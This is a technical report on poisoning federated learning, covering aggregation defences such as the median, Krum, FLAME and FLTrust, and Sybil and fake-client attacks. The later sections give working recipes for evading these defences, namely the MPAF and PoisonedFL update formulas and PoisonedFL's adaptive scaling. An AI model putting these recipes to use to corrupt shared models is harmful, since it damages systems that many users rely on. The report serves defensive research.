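# Poisoning federated learning with fake identities and honest-looking updates

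## How federated learning works and where poisoning enters

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. The owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals, banks or volunteers' computers. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new version of the shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Google, proposed the method and its name. The method was meant for data such as phone photographs and typed text, which were too private or too bulky to collect in a data centre. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google uses it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard,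 Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

Federated learning deployments are either cross-device or cross-silo. Cross-device systems have thousands to billions of clients, mostly phones, and the server selects a tiny fraction of them at a time. Cross-silo systems have at most about a hundred clients, typically companies or hospitals, and all of them take part every time. In both, the clients need not trust one another, and some may be working for an attacker who wants to poison (corrupt) the shared model.

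### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round t the server picks a random set of clients, S_t, and sends each of them the current parameters, a long list of numbers written w_t. Each selected client splits its data into small batches and runs stochastic gradient descent: for every batch it computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's error on that batch grows fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. After one or more passes over its data it returns its new parameters to the server. The server then takes a weighted average, a procedure that McMahan and colleagues named federated averaging:

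$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here n_k is the number of training examples that client k holds, n is the total over the selected clients, and w with the superscript k is the model that client k sent back. If Δ_k stands for client k's update, the difference between the model it returned and the one it received, the same rule reads:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

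The method leaves most of the computation to the client because communication limits training more than computation does. In one setting McMahan and colleagues tested, a client took about 1,200 gradient steps between receiving a model and sending one back. The server receives the resulting model but no record of the individual steps.

A small example shows how one client can control the average. Ten clients with equal amounts of data train a model with a single parameter, currently 2.00. Nine honest clients send updates of 0.08, 0.09, four times 0.10 and three times 0.11, which add up to 0.90. If the tenth client also sends 0.10, the average is 0.10 and the parameter rises to 2.10. If the tenth client sends −5.90 instead, the average is (0.90 − 5.90) / 10 = −0.50 and the parameter falls to 1.50, even though the other nine updates were positive. The tenth client can produce any average a by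 sending 10a − 0.90. The same arithmetic holds for models with millions of parameters, so a single malicious client with inflated gradients is enough to attack plain averaging, as Sharma, Chen and colleagues point out in *FLAIR* (2023).

An attacker can also exploit the weights. Because the server never sees the data, it relies on each client to report its own n_k, and a client that overstates n_k gives its update more weight.

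An update of −5.90 is easy to spot among updates of about 0.10. Robust aggregation rules, which replace the average with a method less sensitive to extreme values, shrink or discard such outliers. The rest of this report concerns attackers who know this.

### What the server cannot see

Federated learning is designed to keep each client's data from the server. This also prevents the server from repeating a client's training to check its update, which could expose most poisoned updates. McMahan and colleagues argue that an update never contains more information than the raw data behind it and generally contains much less, but they acknowledge that it can still contain a lot. For example, if the model's input is a list of which words occur in a message, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed.

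Secure aggregation closes that leak with a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz et al., 2016) introduced an early version for federated learning. Clients usually hide their updates with random masks that cancel when the server adds them. Suppose two clients hold updates of 0.08 and 0.11 and secretly agree on a random number, 37.42. One adds it and sends 37.50, and the other subtracts it and sends −37.31. Neither message reveals an update by itself, but together they add up to 0.19, the true sum.

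The masks also hide the attacker's update. In the ten-client example, the server would compute the total of −5.00 but could not identify which client sent the −5.90. Any defence that compares updates needs access to each one, so it conflicts with this basic form of secure aggregation.

Trusted hardware is one way around the conflict. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. *Voltran* (2024) describes an earlier system, SEAR, that runs attack-resistant aggregation inside Intel's version of such an enclave, so that updates are compared out of the operator's sight. In some newer designs, such as the confidential computations that *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) discusses, devices upload encrypted data instead of updates, and the training runs on the server inside trusted hardware. A malicious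 client in such a system should have no update to forge, though it can still upload bad data. How far the hardware can be relied on is uncertain. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), which presents a deployment of this sort, acknowledges known limitations in current enclaves that affect their security guarantees. Nearly all the research on poisoning still concerns the classic round, in which training happens on the client.

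Even a server that sees every update unencrypted has a harder problem, because honest clients' updates disagree. Much of statistics assumes that data is independent and identically distributed, or IID. In federated learning, this would mean that every client's data is a random draw from one common pool, so honest updates would differ only by sampling noise. In practice, clients' data is non-IID. For example, people type in different languages, such as Welsh and English, and hospitals treat different groups, such as children and miners. As a result, McMahan and colleagues write, a model's error on one client's data may be an arbitrarily bad guide to its error overall.

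To see how much this matters, they split MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, among 100 clients in two ways. In one split, they shuffled the images first. In the other, they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks and gave each client two, so most clients had images of only two digits. With the same training settings, a small image network needed 34 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on the shuffled split and 350 on the sorted one. But differences between clients' data don't always slow training. When they trained a model to predict text from Shakespeare's plays and made each speaking role a client, one setting needed 41 rounds, against 192 when they shuffled the lines among clients. They suspect this is because some roles have a lot of text.

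So a server cannot simply discard unusual updates, because a malicious client's update may look no more unusual than an honest one that would improve the shared model. For example, a client whose data contains only fours and nines sends an update that looks unlike the rest, but the model may badly need that update because few other clients may have any nines.

### The kinds of poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current official taxonomy of these attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker takes control of the model's parameters, which in federated learning means sending the server a malicious update. Data poisoning threatens every kind of machine learning, but most known model poisoning attacks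 target federated learning, because few other systems accept changes to the model from strangers.

In practice, data poisoning and model poisoning differ in whether the client ran the training procedure that the server prescribed. A data poisoner runs it faithfully on bad data. In label flipping, the simplest version, the attacker relabels the examples by a fixed rule. One common rule turns each digit d into 9 − d, so the client trains the model to classify a three as a six. A model poisoner sends numbers that the procedure did not produce, such as the −5.90 above. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, classes attacks that do both as hybrid. In a typical case, the attacker trains on corrupted data and then scales up the resulting update before sending it.

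Model poisoning can produce updates that data poisoning cannot. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. Honest training code will never report a gradient of 7 for this function, whatever data it receives, but a client that writes its own update can submit 7 or a million. Data poisoning is easier, because the attacker only needs to influence what a phone's owner appears to type or photograph. The untampered app then trains on that data and sends the update.

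Attackers also have different goals. Untargeted attacks, which NIST classifies as loss of availability, make the model worse on everything. Targeted attacks make it wrong on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor makes it wrong whenever a trigger is present and leaves it accurate otherwise. The trigger might be a sticker on a stop sign that leads a car to read it as a speed limit, which somebody has to apply. Shejwalkar and colleagues also count "semantic" backdoors, whose trigger is a feature that inputs may already have, such as stripes in the background of a photograph of a car. The attacker need not alter the input in these cases, so NIST's description of backdoors as needing control over inputs at the time of use, as well as over training, is too narrow for federated learning.

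The damage from poisoning can be hard to notice. NIST considers untargeted poisoning usually detectable because ordinary accuracy measurements show a large drop, but Shejwalkar and colleagues argue, in effect, that a sensible attacker will avoid causing one. If a company's model reaches 80% accuracy when it could have reached 85%, the company has no benchmark for detecting the loss. Backdoors are even harder to notice because they barely change accuracy on ordinary inputs.

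### How strong an attacker to assume

Whether a defence works depends on the attacker, and papers in this field assume very different attackers. A paper's assumptions about the attacker are called its threat model. These are roughly the main ways threat models differ.

| Dimension | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clients | One in ten thousand, or a single client | A fifth to a half of all clients |
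| Knowledge | The data on its own clients | The current model, the aggregation rule and every honest update |
| Control | Training data only | The whole client, including the update it sends |
| Timing | Corrupts the data once, before training | Adapts in every round in which its clients take part |
| Collusion | Clients act separately | Clients share data and coordinate their updates |

Sharma and colleagues assume strong attackers who collude, read the honest clients' gradients and know the server's aggregation rule. With 20% of the clients, these attackers cut an image classifier's accuracy from 70% to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. Access to everyone's gradients is a strong assumption, particularly if the system uses secure aggregation. But an attacker can often estimate the honest clients' updates instead, by training honestly on the data of the clients it controls.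 The estimate is less accurate when data is non-IID.

Shejwalkar and colleagues think most of this literature assumes far too powerful an attacker. Of eight combinations of control, knowledge and timing, they consider only two practical. In the first, a data poisoning attack, the attacker cannot see the model and corrupts the data once. In the second, a model poisoning attack, the attacker has broken into the device, sees the model and adapts as training goes on. They estimate that an attacker could realistically compromise at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, whereas earlier papers on untargeted attacks assumed 20% to 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to compromise 250 million phones to reach 25%.

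At the shares of malicious clients they consider realistic, plain averaging held up better than earlier papers had led people to expect. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% under data poisoning and to 73.4% under model poisoning. They call this highly robust, which seems odd when one malicious client in ten thousand can lower accuracy by ten points. Their case is stronger when the server uses one of the existing robust rules, because then even 1% of malicious clients lowers accuracy by less than one point in most settings.

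When an attacker controls only a small share of clients, the server also selects them less often. If the server picks 50 clients per round and one client in ten thousand is malicious, it selects a malicious client about once in 200 rounds. This matters most for backdoors. According to NIST, the model mostly forgets a backdoor when the compromised clients do not take part regularly. A backdoor lasts longer, however, if the attacker plants it in parameters that honest training rarely changes.

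Shejwalkar and colleagues base their estimate of 0.01% partly on the cost of compromising real devices. They estimate that an attacker who buys phones and breaks into them pays about 25 dollars per device, so compromising 0.01% of Gboard's installations would cost 2.5 million dollars before the engineers' wages. They also explicitly assume that the system already keeps out Sybil attacks, in which one attacker runs many fake clients. If a fake client costs a few cents, the realistic share depends on how much the attacker is willing to spend. In a cross-silo system, one compromised hospital among twenty is 5% of the clients, but Shejwalkar and colleagues expect contracts and professionally maintained software to make model poisoning unlikely there.

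### Two disguises

An attacker can get past the server's defences by disguising who it is or what it sends. To pass checks on the sender, it can create many fake clients, steal a credential (whatever the system accepts as evidence that a client may take part), or behave well until a reputation score gives its updates weight. To pass checks on the content, it can keep its update within the ordinary range of honest ones, or run the prescribed training on data it has corrupted. Combining the disguises makes the attack stronger. In the ten-client example, a lone attacker limited to plausible updates could send 0.08 and hardly move the average. If a thousand fake clients each sent 0.08 alongside the nine honest clients' updates, the average would be within a fraction of a per cent of 0.08, and every update would still be one that an honest client might have sent.

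## How defences compare updates with one another

A server that cannot see its clients' data can still compare the updates they send. Most defences against poisoning assume that honest updates lie close together, because every honest client is trying to improve the same model. They also assume that malicious updates lie apart from the honest ones, because they have to pull the model somewhere else. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) state in *EnCAgg* that malicious updates generally differ from honest ones by more than honest ones differ among themselves. If that holds, the server only needs to find where most of the updates are, and doesn't need to know what a good update looks like.

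Aggregation rules built on this premise are often called Byzantine-robust, after the computer-science term for a participant that may send anything. Here n is the number of clients in a round (in federated averaging it was the number of training examples), and f is the number of malicious clients. For example, if four honest clients send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2 for a single parameter and a malicious client sends −5, the honest updates average 1.05 but the mean of all five is −0.16, so plain averaging moves the parameter the wrong way.

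### The middle value of each parameter

The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately. For parameter j, the server lines up the n numbers that the clients sent and takes the middle one:

$$A[j] = \operatorname{median}(\Delta_1[j], \dots, \Delta_n[j])$$

Here A is the combined update that the server applies to the model. In the example the sorted values are −5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the median is 1.0. Sending −5,000 instead of −5 would not change the median, and whatever the attacker sends, it stays between 1.0 and 1.1. If the client that sent 1.2 were also malicious and sent −5, the median would fall to 0.9, still an honest client's value. A third malicious client sending −5 would move the median to −5. The median therefore stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

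The trimmed mean discards the k largest and k smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest:

$$A[j] = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} \Delta_{(i)}[j]$$

where Δ with subscript (i) is the i-th smallest value. With k = 1, the server drops −5 and 1.2 and averages the other three, which gives 1.0. The trimmed mean uses more of the clients' information than the median does, but the server has to choose k in advance. With two clients at −5 and k still at 1, one of them survives the trimming, and the result is (−5 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 3 = −1.03.

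*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports a case like this, in which six clients trained a model to forecast engine failure. Two coordinated attackers drove the model's error to 84.0 under the trimmed mean and 37.3 under the median. Both rules kept the error below 18 under a label-flipping attack.

All of this assumes that every client counts equally. A server can instead weight the median by the amount of data each client has, as federated averaging does. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested the weighted median on medical datasets that keep their original division among hospitals. In one, six centres hold images of skin lesions, and the largest has 53.4% of the training images. The weighted median therefore always falls on that centre's value, so it alone determines the model. When that centre attacked, accuracy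 fell to about 12%, close to random guessing. Malkani assumed that hospitals report their data sizes truthfully, and noted that inflated counts would break the weighted rules sooner.

### The update with the closest neighbours

The median of each parameter can produce a combined update that no client sent. Krum avoids this by choosing one client's whole update. The server measures the distance between every pair of updates, and gives each update a score, the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours:

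$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where N_i is that set of neighbours. The update with the lowest score becomes the combined update. In the example n is 5 and the server sets f to 1, so each score counts two neighbours.

| Update | Two nearest neighbours | Squared distances | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
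| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| −5 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 34.81 + 36.00 | 70.81 |

The updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score, and Krum returns one of them. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = n − f = 4, it averages the four honest updates and returns 1.05.

Each honest update has n − f − 1 other honest updates to draw on, so it can always fill its list of neighbours without a malicious one. Krum also requires n to be at least 2f + 3, which means each list holds at least f + 1 neighbours. At most f − 1 of a malicious update's neighbours can also be malicious, so at least two must be honest, and its score has to reflect its distance from them. This protection disappears if there are more attackers than the server planned for. For example, if three of the five clients send exactly −5, each has two neighbours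 at distance zero, and Krum picks −5 because its score is zero.

Several later rules use Krum as a component. Bulyan selects updates with Krum and then takes their trimmed mean. It requires n to be at least 4f + 3. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) averages each update with its nearest neighbours before applying Multi-Krum.

### Clustering by direction

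Distance mixes up two properties of an update: which way it points and how long it is. FLAME, a defence designed against backdoors, deals with them one after the other. It starts with the cosine distance between each pair of updates:

$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_j \rVert}$$

The cosine distance between two updates is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. The server passes these distances to HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points in dense regions and leaves isolated points out. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) tested a version in which a cluster must contain more than half of the clients, so at most one cluster can exist. The server discards every update outside that cluster.

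An attacker could pass this step with an enormous update that points in an honest direction. The server therefore computes S, the median length of all the updates, and shortens any longer update in the cluster to S. It then averages the cluster, C, and adds random noise to every parameter to wash out whatever remains of a backdoor:

$$A = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \Delta_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad \sigma = \lambda S$$

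In the five-client example, the four positive updates form the cluster. The lengths are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 5, so S is 1.1. The server cuts 1.2 to 1.1, and the average becomes 1.025 before noise.

The factor λ sets the trade-off between erasing a backdoor and damaging the model. FLAME calculates λ with a formula from differential privacy, a theory of how much noise hides one contributor's influence. The formula is λ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, where smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection and more noise. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* sets λ to 0.001.

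Some simpler clustering defences use K-means to split the updates into two groups and keep the larger. *EnCAgg* points out that they do this even in a round when nobody attacks, so they discard honest updates unnecessarily. FLAME partly avoids this flaw by using HDBSCAN, which doesn't force a split. HDBSCAN can still fail, because honest updates can be scattered enough to look like isolated points, while carefully made malicious ones can form a dense cluster.

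### Comparison with the server's own update

FLTrust replaces the majority with a reference. The server holds a small dataset that it knows to be clean, called the root dataset, and trains on it in every round to produce its own update, Δ_0. Each client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero:

$$T_i = \max\!\left(0, \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right)$$

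The server rescales every update to the length of its own and averages them, using the trust scores as weights:

$$A = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\, \Delta_i$$

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0). A client that sends (3, 4) gets a trust score of 0.6, and its update shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). A client that sends (2, 0) gets a score of 1, and its update shrinks to (1, 0). A third sends (−5, 0) and gets a score of 0. The combined update is (0.85, 0.30), and it would be the same if a thousand clients had sent (−5, 0). FLTrust can therefore tolerate any number of attackers whose updates point away from the server's.

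Each of the other rules is designed to withstand only a limited number of malicious clients, and this limit matters most in small groups. The table gives the limit for each rule.

| Rule | Condition | Of 4 clients | Of 6 clients | Of 20 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median; trimmed mean with k = f | f < n/2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| FLAME | f < n/2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
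| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| FLTrust | a clean root dataset | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Krum's guarantee does not cover a group of four hospitals that wants protection against one malicious member. A rule may still work without a guarantee, however. In the aircraft-engine study, Krum with f = 2 kept the error at 20.8 against two attackers among six clients, one client fewer than the guarantee requires.

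Researchers disagree about whether a server can get a root dataset. Sharma and colleagues argue that it cannot, because collecting clients' data would violate their privacy and a small sample would not represent clients whose data differ so much. The objection seems strongest for data such as private messages. A company could pay people to write or photograph examples, but it would have to guess what its clients' data look like. *EnCAgg* replaces the dataset with a few clients that the server knows to be honest, but the server would need a way to establish their honesty.

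### Results against crude attacks

A crude attacker does not try to make its updates look honest. In a sign-flipping attack, it multiplies the honest update by a negative number. In a Gaussian attack, it sends random noise. In BadNets, a basic backdoor attack, it adds a trigger to some of its training images and relabels them as its target class.

*FedReason* (2026) tested sign flipping on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with three of ten clients malicious. Without an attack, the model reached about 87.8% accuracy. With plain averaging, the attack reduced accuracy to chance level. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum kept it at 51% to 57%, still more than thirty points below the accuracy without an attack, and FLTrust kept it at 86.0%.

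Under label flipping, the simpler rules were worse than no defence. Plain averaging kept 78.9% accuracy, while the median and trimmed mean kept 71% to 72% and Krum only 52.7%. FLTrust again came close to the attack-free model, at 86.2%. Each comparison rests on two runs, but gaps this large are unlikely to be noise.

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers far more combinations of attack and defence. The table shows accuracy on the MNIST digits when clients send a single gradient per round, averaged over eight model poisoning attacks. Six of the attacks use updates designed to get past defences, and only Gaussian noise and sign flipping are crude, so the averages probably understate how well the defences handle crude attacks.

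| Rule | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2% | 47.0% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 70.3% | 46.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% |

FLTrust leads in both columns, but the benchmark used root data from the same distribution as the clients' data, which is about the best case for FLTrust.

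Crude attacks can still do damage, even though the classic rules were built to stop them. Across all the defences and settings that Zhang and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise cut average accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3% and sign flipping cut it to 54.2%. All but one of the shaped attacks left it above 65%. They say that Krum, Multi-Krum and the median can deal with crude attacks effectively, but that several other defences look for particular patterns and let very large updates through.

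The defences rank differently against backdoors. Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks that corrupt training data, including BadNets, on MNIST and measured how often the backdoor or other targeted error worked. The average success rate was 76.7% with plain averaging, 69.2% with the trimmed mean, 42.4% with the median, 29.1% with Krum, 22.2% with FLAME and 18.8% with FLTrust. In the aircraft-engine study, a lone attacker's backdoor worked 45.8% of the time under plain averaging, 18.2% under the trimmed mean, 11.6% under the median and 3.4% under Krum. Krum may do well here because it discards most updates, while the trimmed mean still averages in whatever it doesn't trim.

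Small choices in the code can change results like these. In *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (2026), all 20 runs of FLAME on one CIFAR-10 network broke down after six to eight rounds. A replay with a different network suggested a likely cause. Clients' updates included running statistics that the network uses to rescale its signals, and after clipping and noise some of the variances were negative, which is mathematically impossible. When the researchers left those statistics out of the defences' calculations, backdoors became less successful under Multi-Krum but more successful under FLTrust, where the share of malicious updates that got through rose from about 26% to about 60%.

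*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) finds that tests of federated backdoors are neither standardised nor reliable. *Decoding FL Defenses*, a survey of 50 defence papers, warns that flawed experimental set-ups create a false sense of security.

Malkani's hospital experiments show that a test can also make a defence look worse than it is. When a large hospital turns malicious, the model loses that hospital's honest data and is also attacked. To separate the two effects, Malkani ran each attack alongside a control in which the attacking hospital did not take part. When the Cleveland hospital, which holds 41% of the heart-disease data, attacked a model protected by the median, accuracy fell by almost 19 points. It fell by 19.1 points in the control, so the median had stopped the attack almost completely.

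### What honest clients with unusual data lose

None of these rules can determine why an update is unusual. Suppose three honest clients have such different data that their updates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average of these updates moves every parameter by a third, but their coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model learns nothing from them. Krum would use only one of the three. FLAME would discard any client outside the majority cluster, and FLTrust would give no weight to a client whose update is at right angles to the server's own.

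In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, without an attack, the defences' average accuracy was only slightly lower on non-IID data (93.7%) than on IID data (96.9%). Under attack, the difference was much larger: accuracy fell from 91.9% to 52.3% for the median defence and from 94.4% to 55.0% for FLAME. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) likewise found that Multi-Krum withstands very large malicious updates but fails when clients' data differ strongly, and that rules which treat each parameter separately perform substantially worse on such data.

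Malkani measured which honest hospitals lose influence under these defences when there is no attacker, and found that it is not always the smallest. In the heart-disease data, the Swiss hospital has only 30 training patients and sends the most distant updates, and the median gave it about half of an equal share of influence. In the skin-lesion data, the largest centre, which has more than half of the images, sent the most distant updates, so the median halved its influence. Balanced accuracy, which counts every type of lesion equally, fell from 49.6% with unweighted averaging to 44.3% with the median and 23.2% with Krum. On breast-cancer data from six regions, Krum chose the update from Canada, the region with the fewest patients, 4.4 times as often as it would if it chose each region equally often. The model's ability to rank patients by survival fell from 82.0 to 69.0 on a scale where 100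 is perfect.

A server can reduce these losses by giving a suspicious update less weight instead of excluding it. In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (2026), two such weighting schemes kept accuracy high under label flipping even though they accepted every malicious update. A stricter version, which excluded updates outside an accepted range, barely reduced accuracy when clients' data were moderately unequal. When the data were very unequal, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.3 points because more honest updates fell outside the range. Widening the range would readmit those clients, along with any attacker whose update is no more unusual than theirs.

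Clients that a rule ignores also have little reason to take part. Malkani compared how well the model worked on each hospital's own patients with and without that hospital in the group. In the skin-lesion data, a hospital could lose up to 42 points by staying out. But under the weighted median, where the largest hospital alone determines the model, the other five lost at most 0.7 points.

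## Fake, stolen and multiplied identities

The median, Krum and most of the other rules protect a model only while malicious clients stay below a certain share of all clients. But the server counts accounts or keys, and one person can hold many of them. Douceur analysed this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files or run calculations for one another. These networks guard against bad members by giving the same job to several computers. If one computer poses as several, it may receive every copy. Douceur called this forging of identities a Sybil attack.

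If m fake clients join h honest ones, the fakes make up m / (h + m) of the total. With 1,000 honest clients, 250 fakes are 20% of the total and 1,000 are half. Bulyan's guarantee stops holding at 333 fakes, Krum's at 998 and the median's at 1,000. An attacker may need fewer if the server picks clients at random. With 667 fakes, or 40% of the total, a random draw of 50 clients includes at least 25 fakes about one time in ten, and the median's guarantee doesn't hold in those rounds.

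A network could make each newcomer prove that it is a separate machine, for example by solving a computational puzzle or storing a large file. Douceur proved that such tests limit fakes only loosely. The weakest honest member has to be able to pass, so an attacker with 200 times that member's resources can pass as 200 members. In federated learning, the weakest honest client might be an old phone, while the attacker might have a rack of servers. The network also has to test everyone at the same time, or the attacker can use one machine to solve puzzle after puzzle and register a new identity each time. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much either, because an attacker with enough accepted identities to vouch for a new one can add as many more as it likes.

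Douceur concluded that a large network can realistically prevent Sybil attacks only with a trusted authority that ties each identity to one participant. A central federated learning server is such an authority only if it has some way to tell participants apart. Its operators may also rely on another organisation's authority without realising it. One storage network that Douceur discusses identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on the organisation that allocates those addresses. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, unrelated to the storage network, would have removed much of that protection.

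### Four ways to obtain standing

An attacker can get a server to accept malicious updates by registering fake identities, compromising an enrolled device, or stealing or forging a credential. The attacker may also already be a legitimate member. The checks an attacker can pass differ between these routes.

| Route | Checks it passes | Check that might stop it | Honest data it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
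| Registering many identities | Sign-up, once per fake | A limit of one identity per person or device | None |
| Compromising an enrolled device | Account, key and proof that the device is real | Proof of which code the device is running | The owner's |
| Stealing or forging a credential | Any check of the credential alone | A credential that works on only one device | None |
| Being a legitimate member who turns malicious | Every identity check | None | The member's own |

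Adding a fake client takes roughly as much effort as passing the sign-up check once more, which is almost none if an app accepts every installation. Compromised devices take more effort because the attacker has to break into each one, but each comes with a real account and perhaps months of past honest updates. The attacker can also train on the owner's data to learn what an honest update looks like.

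If the server checks only a client's key, an attacker who steals that key can act as the client from any computer. Credentials signed by an authority are harder to forge, because the attacker usually has to steal the authority's signing key or trick the authority into signing. But an attacker who gets the signing key can create any number of valid identities.

A legitimate member can attack without a fake identity. The hospitals that turned malicious in Malkani's experiments were real members with real patients, so no identity check would have excluded them. The server can judge such a member only by what it sends. However, the member usually controls only one identity, and the other participants know who it is.

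### Attacks that need only fake clients

A fake client has no honest data to train on, but the server sends it the current model whenever it selects it. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, showed that this is enough to damage the model. The attacker picks a useless model with the same structure, such as one with random parameters. If w′ stands for this base model, each fake client i sends the following update in every round:

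$$\Delta_i = \lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

The update points from the current model towards the useless one, and the factor λ scales it up enough to outweigh honest updates. Cao and Gong usually set λ to a million, although any value of at least 1 worked about as well in their tests.

The simulation had 1,000 genuine clients. With plain averaging, adding ten fake clients was enough to reduce the model's accuracy to the level of random guessing. The trimmed mean did better, but on Purchase, a dataset of customers' shopping records, 100 fakes still cut accuracy by 32% and 250 cut it by 49%. This happened even though the server was given the number of fakes, an unrealistic advantage, and trimmed exactly that many values from each end.

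Trimming fails here because it also removes honest values. In the earlier five-client example, the trimmed mean was 1.0, slightly below the honest average of 1.05. An error this small matters little in one round, but it can add up if the fakes push in the same direction every round. Cao and Gong also tried fakes that sent random noise or reversed the model's last change. These lowered the accuracy of models trained with the trimmed mean on Purchase by at most 4%, probably because their effects cancelled out between rounds.

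Shortening overlong updates before trimming helped only partly. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the model reached 85% accuracy without an attack. Under attack, it reached at most 68%, whatever limit the server set on update length. A tight limit weakened the attack more but also shortened honest updates, so the model learned less.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that MPAF's pushes also partly cancel out. In their test, more than 35% of the numbers in a fake's update changed sign from one round to the next. In their own attack, PoisonedFL, the attacker randomly assigns +1 or −1 to each model parameter in advance, and the fakes push the parameter in that direction in every round. Moving a model far enough in a random direction ruins it, even though the direction has nothing to do with the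 data.

The attacker still has to decide how hard to push. The fakes' update in round t is

$$\Delta_i = \lambda_t\,(v_t \odot s), \qquad \lambda_t = c_t\,\lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The list v_t sets the relative size of the push on each parameter. To estimate it, the attacker takes the model's last change, subtracts the fakes' own last update after scaling it to the same length, and uses the sizes of what remains. This is a guess at how much honest clients are moving each parameter. The factor λ_t sets the overall size as a multiple, c_t, of the model's last change. It starts at 8 times.

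If a defence seems to be blocking the fakes, the attacker makes their updates smaller. To check, it counts how many parameters have moved in the direction of s over the last 50 rounds. In a model with a million parameters, about 500,000 would match by chance, and the probability of more than about 501,200 matching by chance is less than 1%. If the count is below this threshold of about 501,200, the attacker multiplies c_t by 0.7 and tries again, but never lets c_t fall below 0.5. The attacker can therefore adapt without knowing which defence is in use.

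Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fakes. They call this 20% because, like Cao and Gong, they divide the number of fakes by the number of genuine clients. The fakes make up 16.7% of all clients. The table shows the percentage of MNIST digits that the model got wrong.

| Rule | No attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 2.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 2.8% | 75.3% |
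| Median | 4.7% | 8.7% | 86.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| FLAME | 2.9% | 2.7% | 88.6% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 3.4% | 88.7% |

Under most of these rules, PoisonedFL left the model little better than random guessing, which would get about 90% wrong, even though the fakes were far from a majority. FLTrust failed even though it doesn't rely on a majority. Some other combinations of dataset and defence held up better. On Purchase, FLAME kept the error to 28.1%, compared with 12.3% without an attack. With only 60 fakes, PoisonedFL still broke every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

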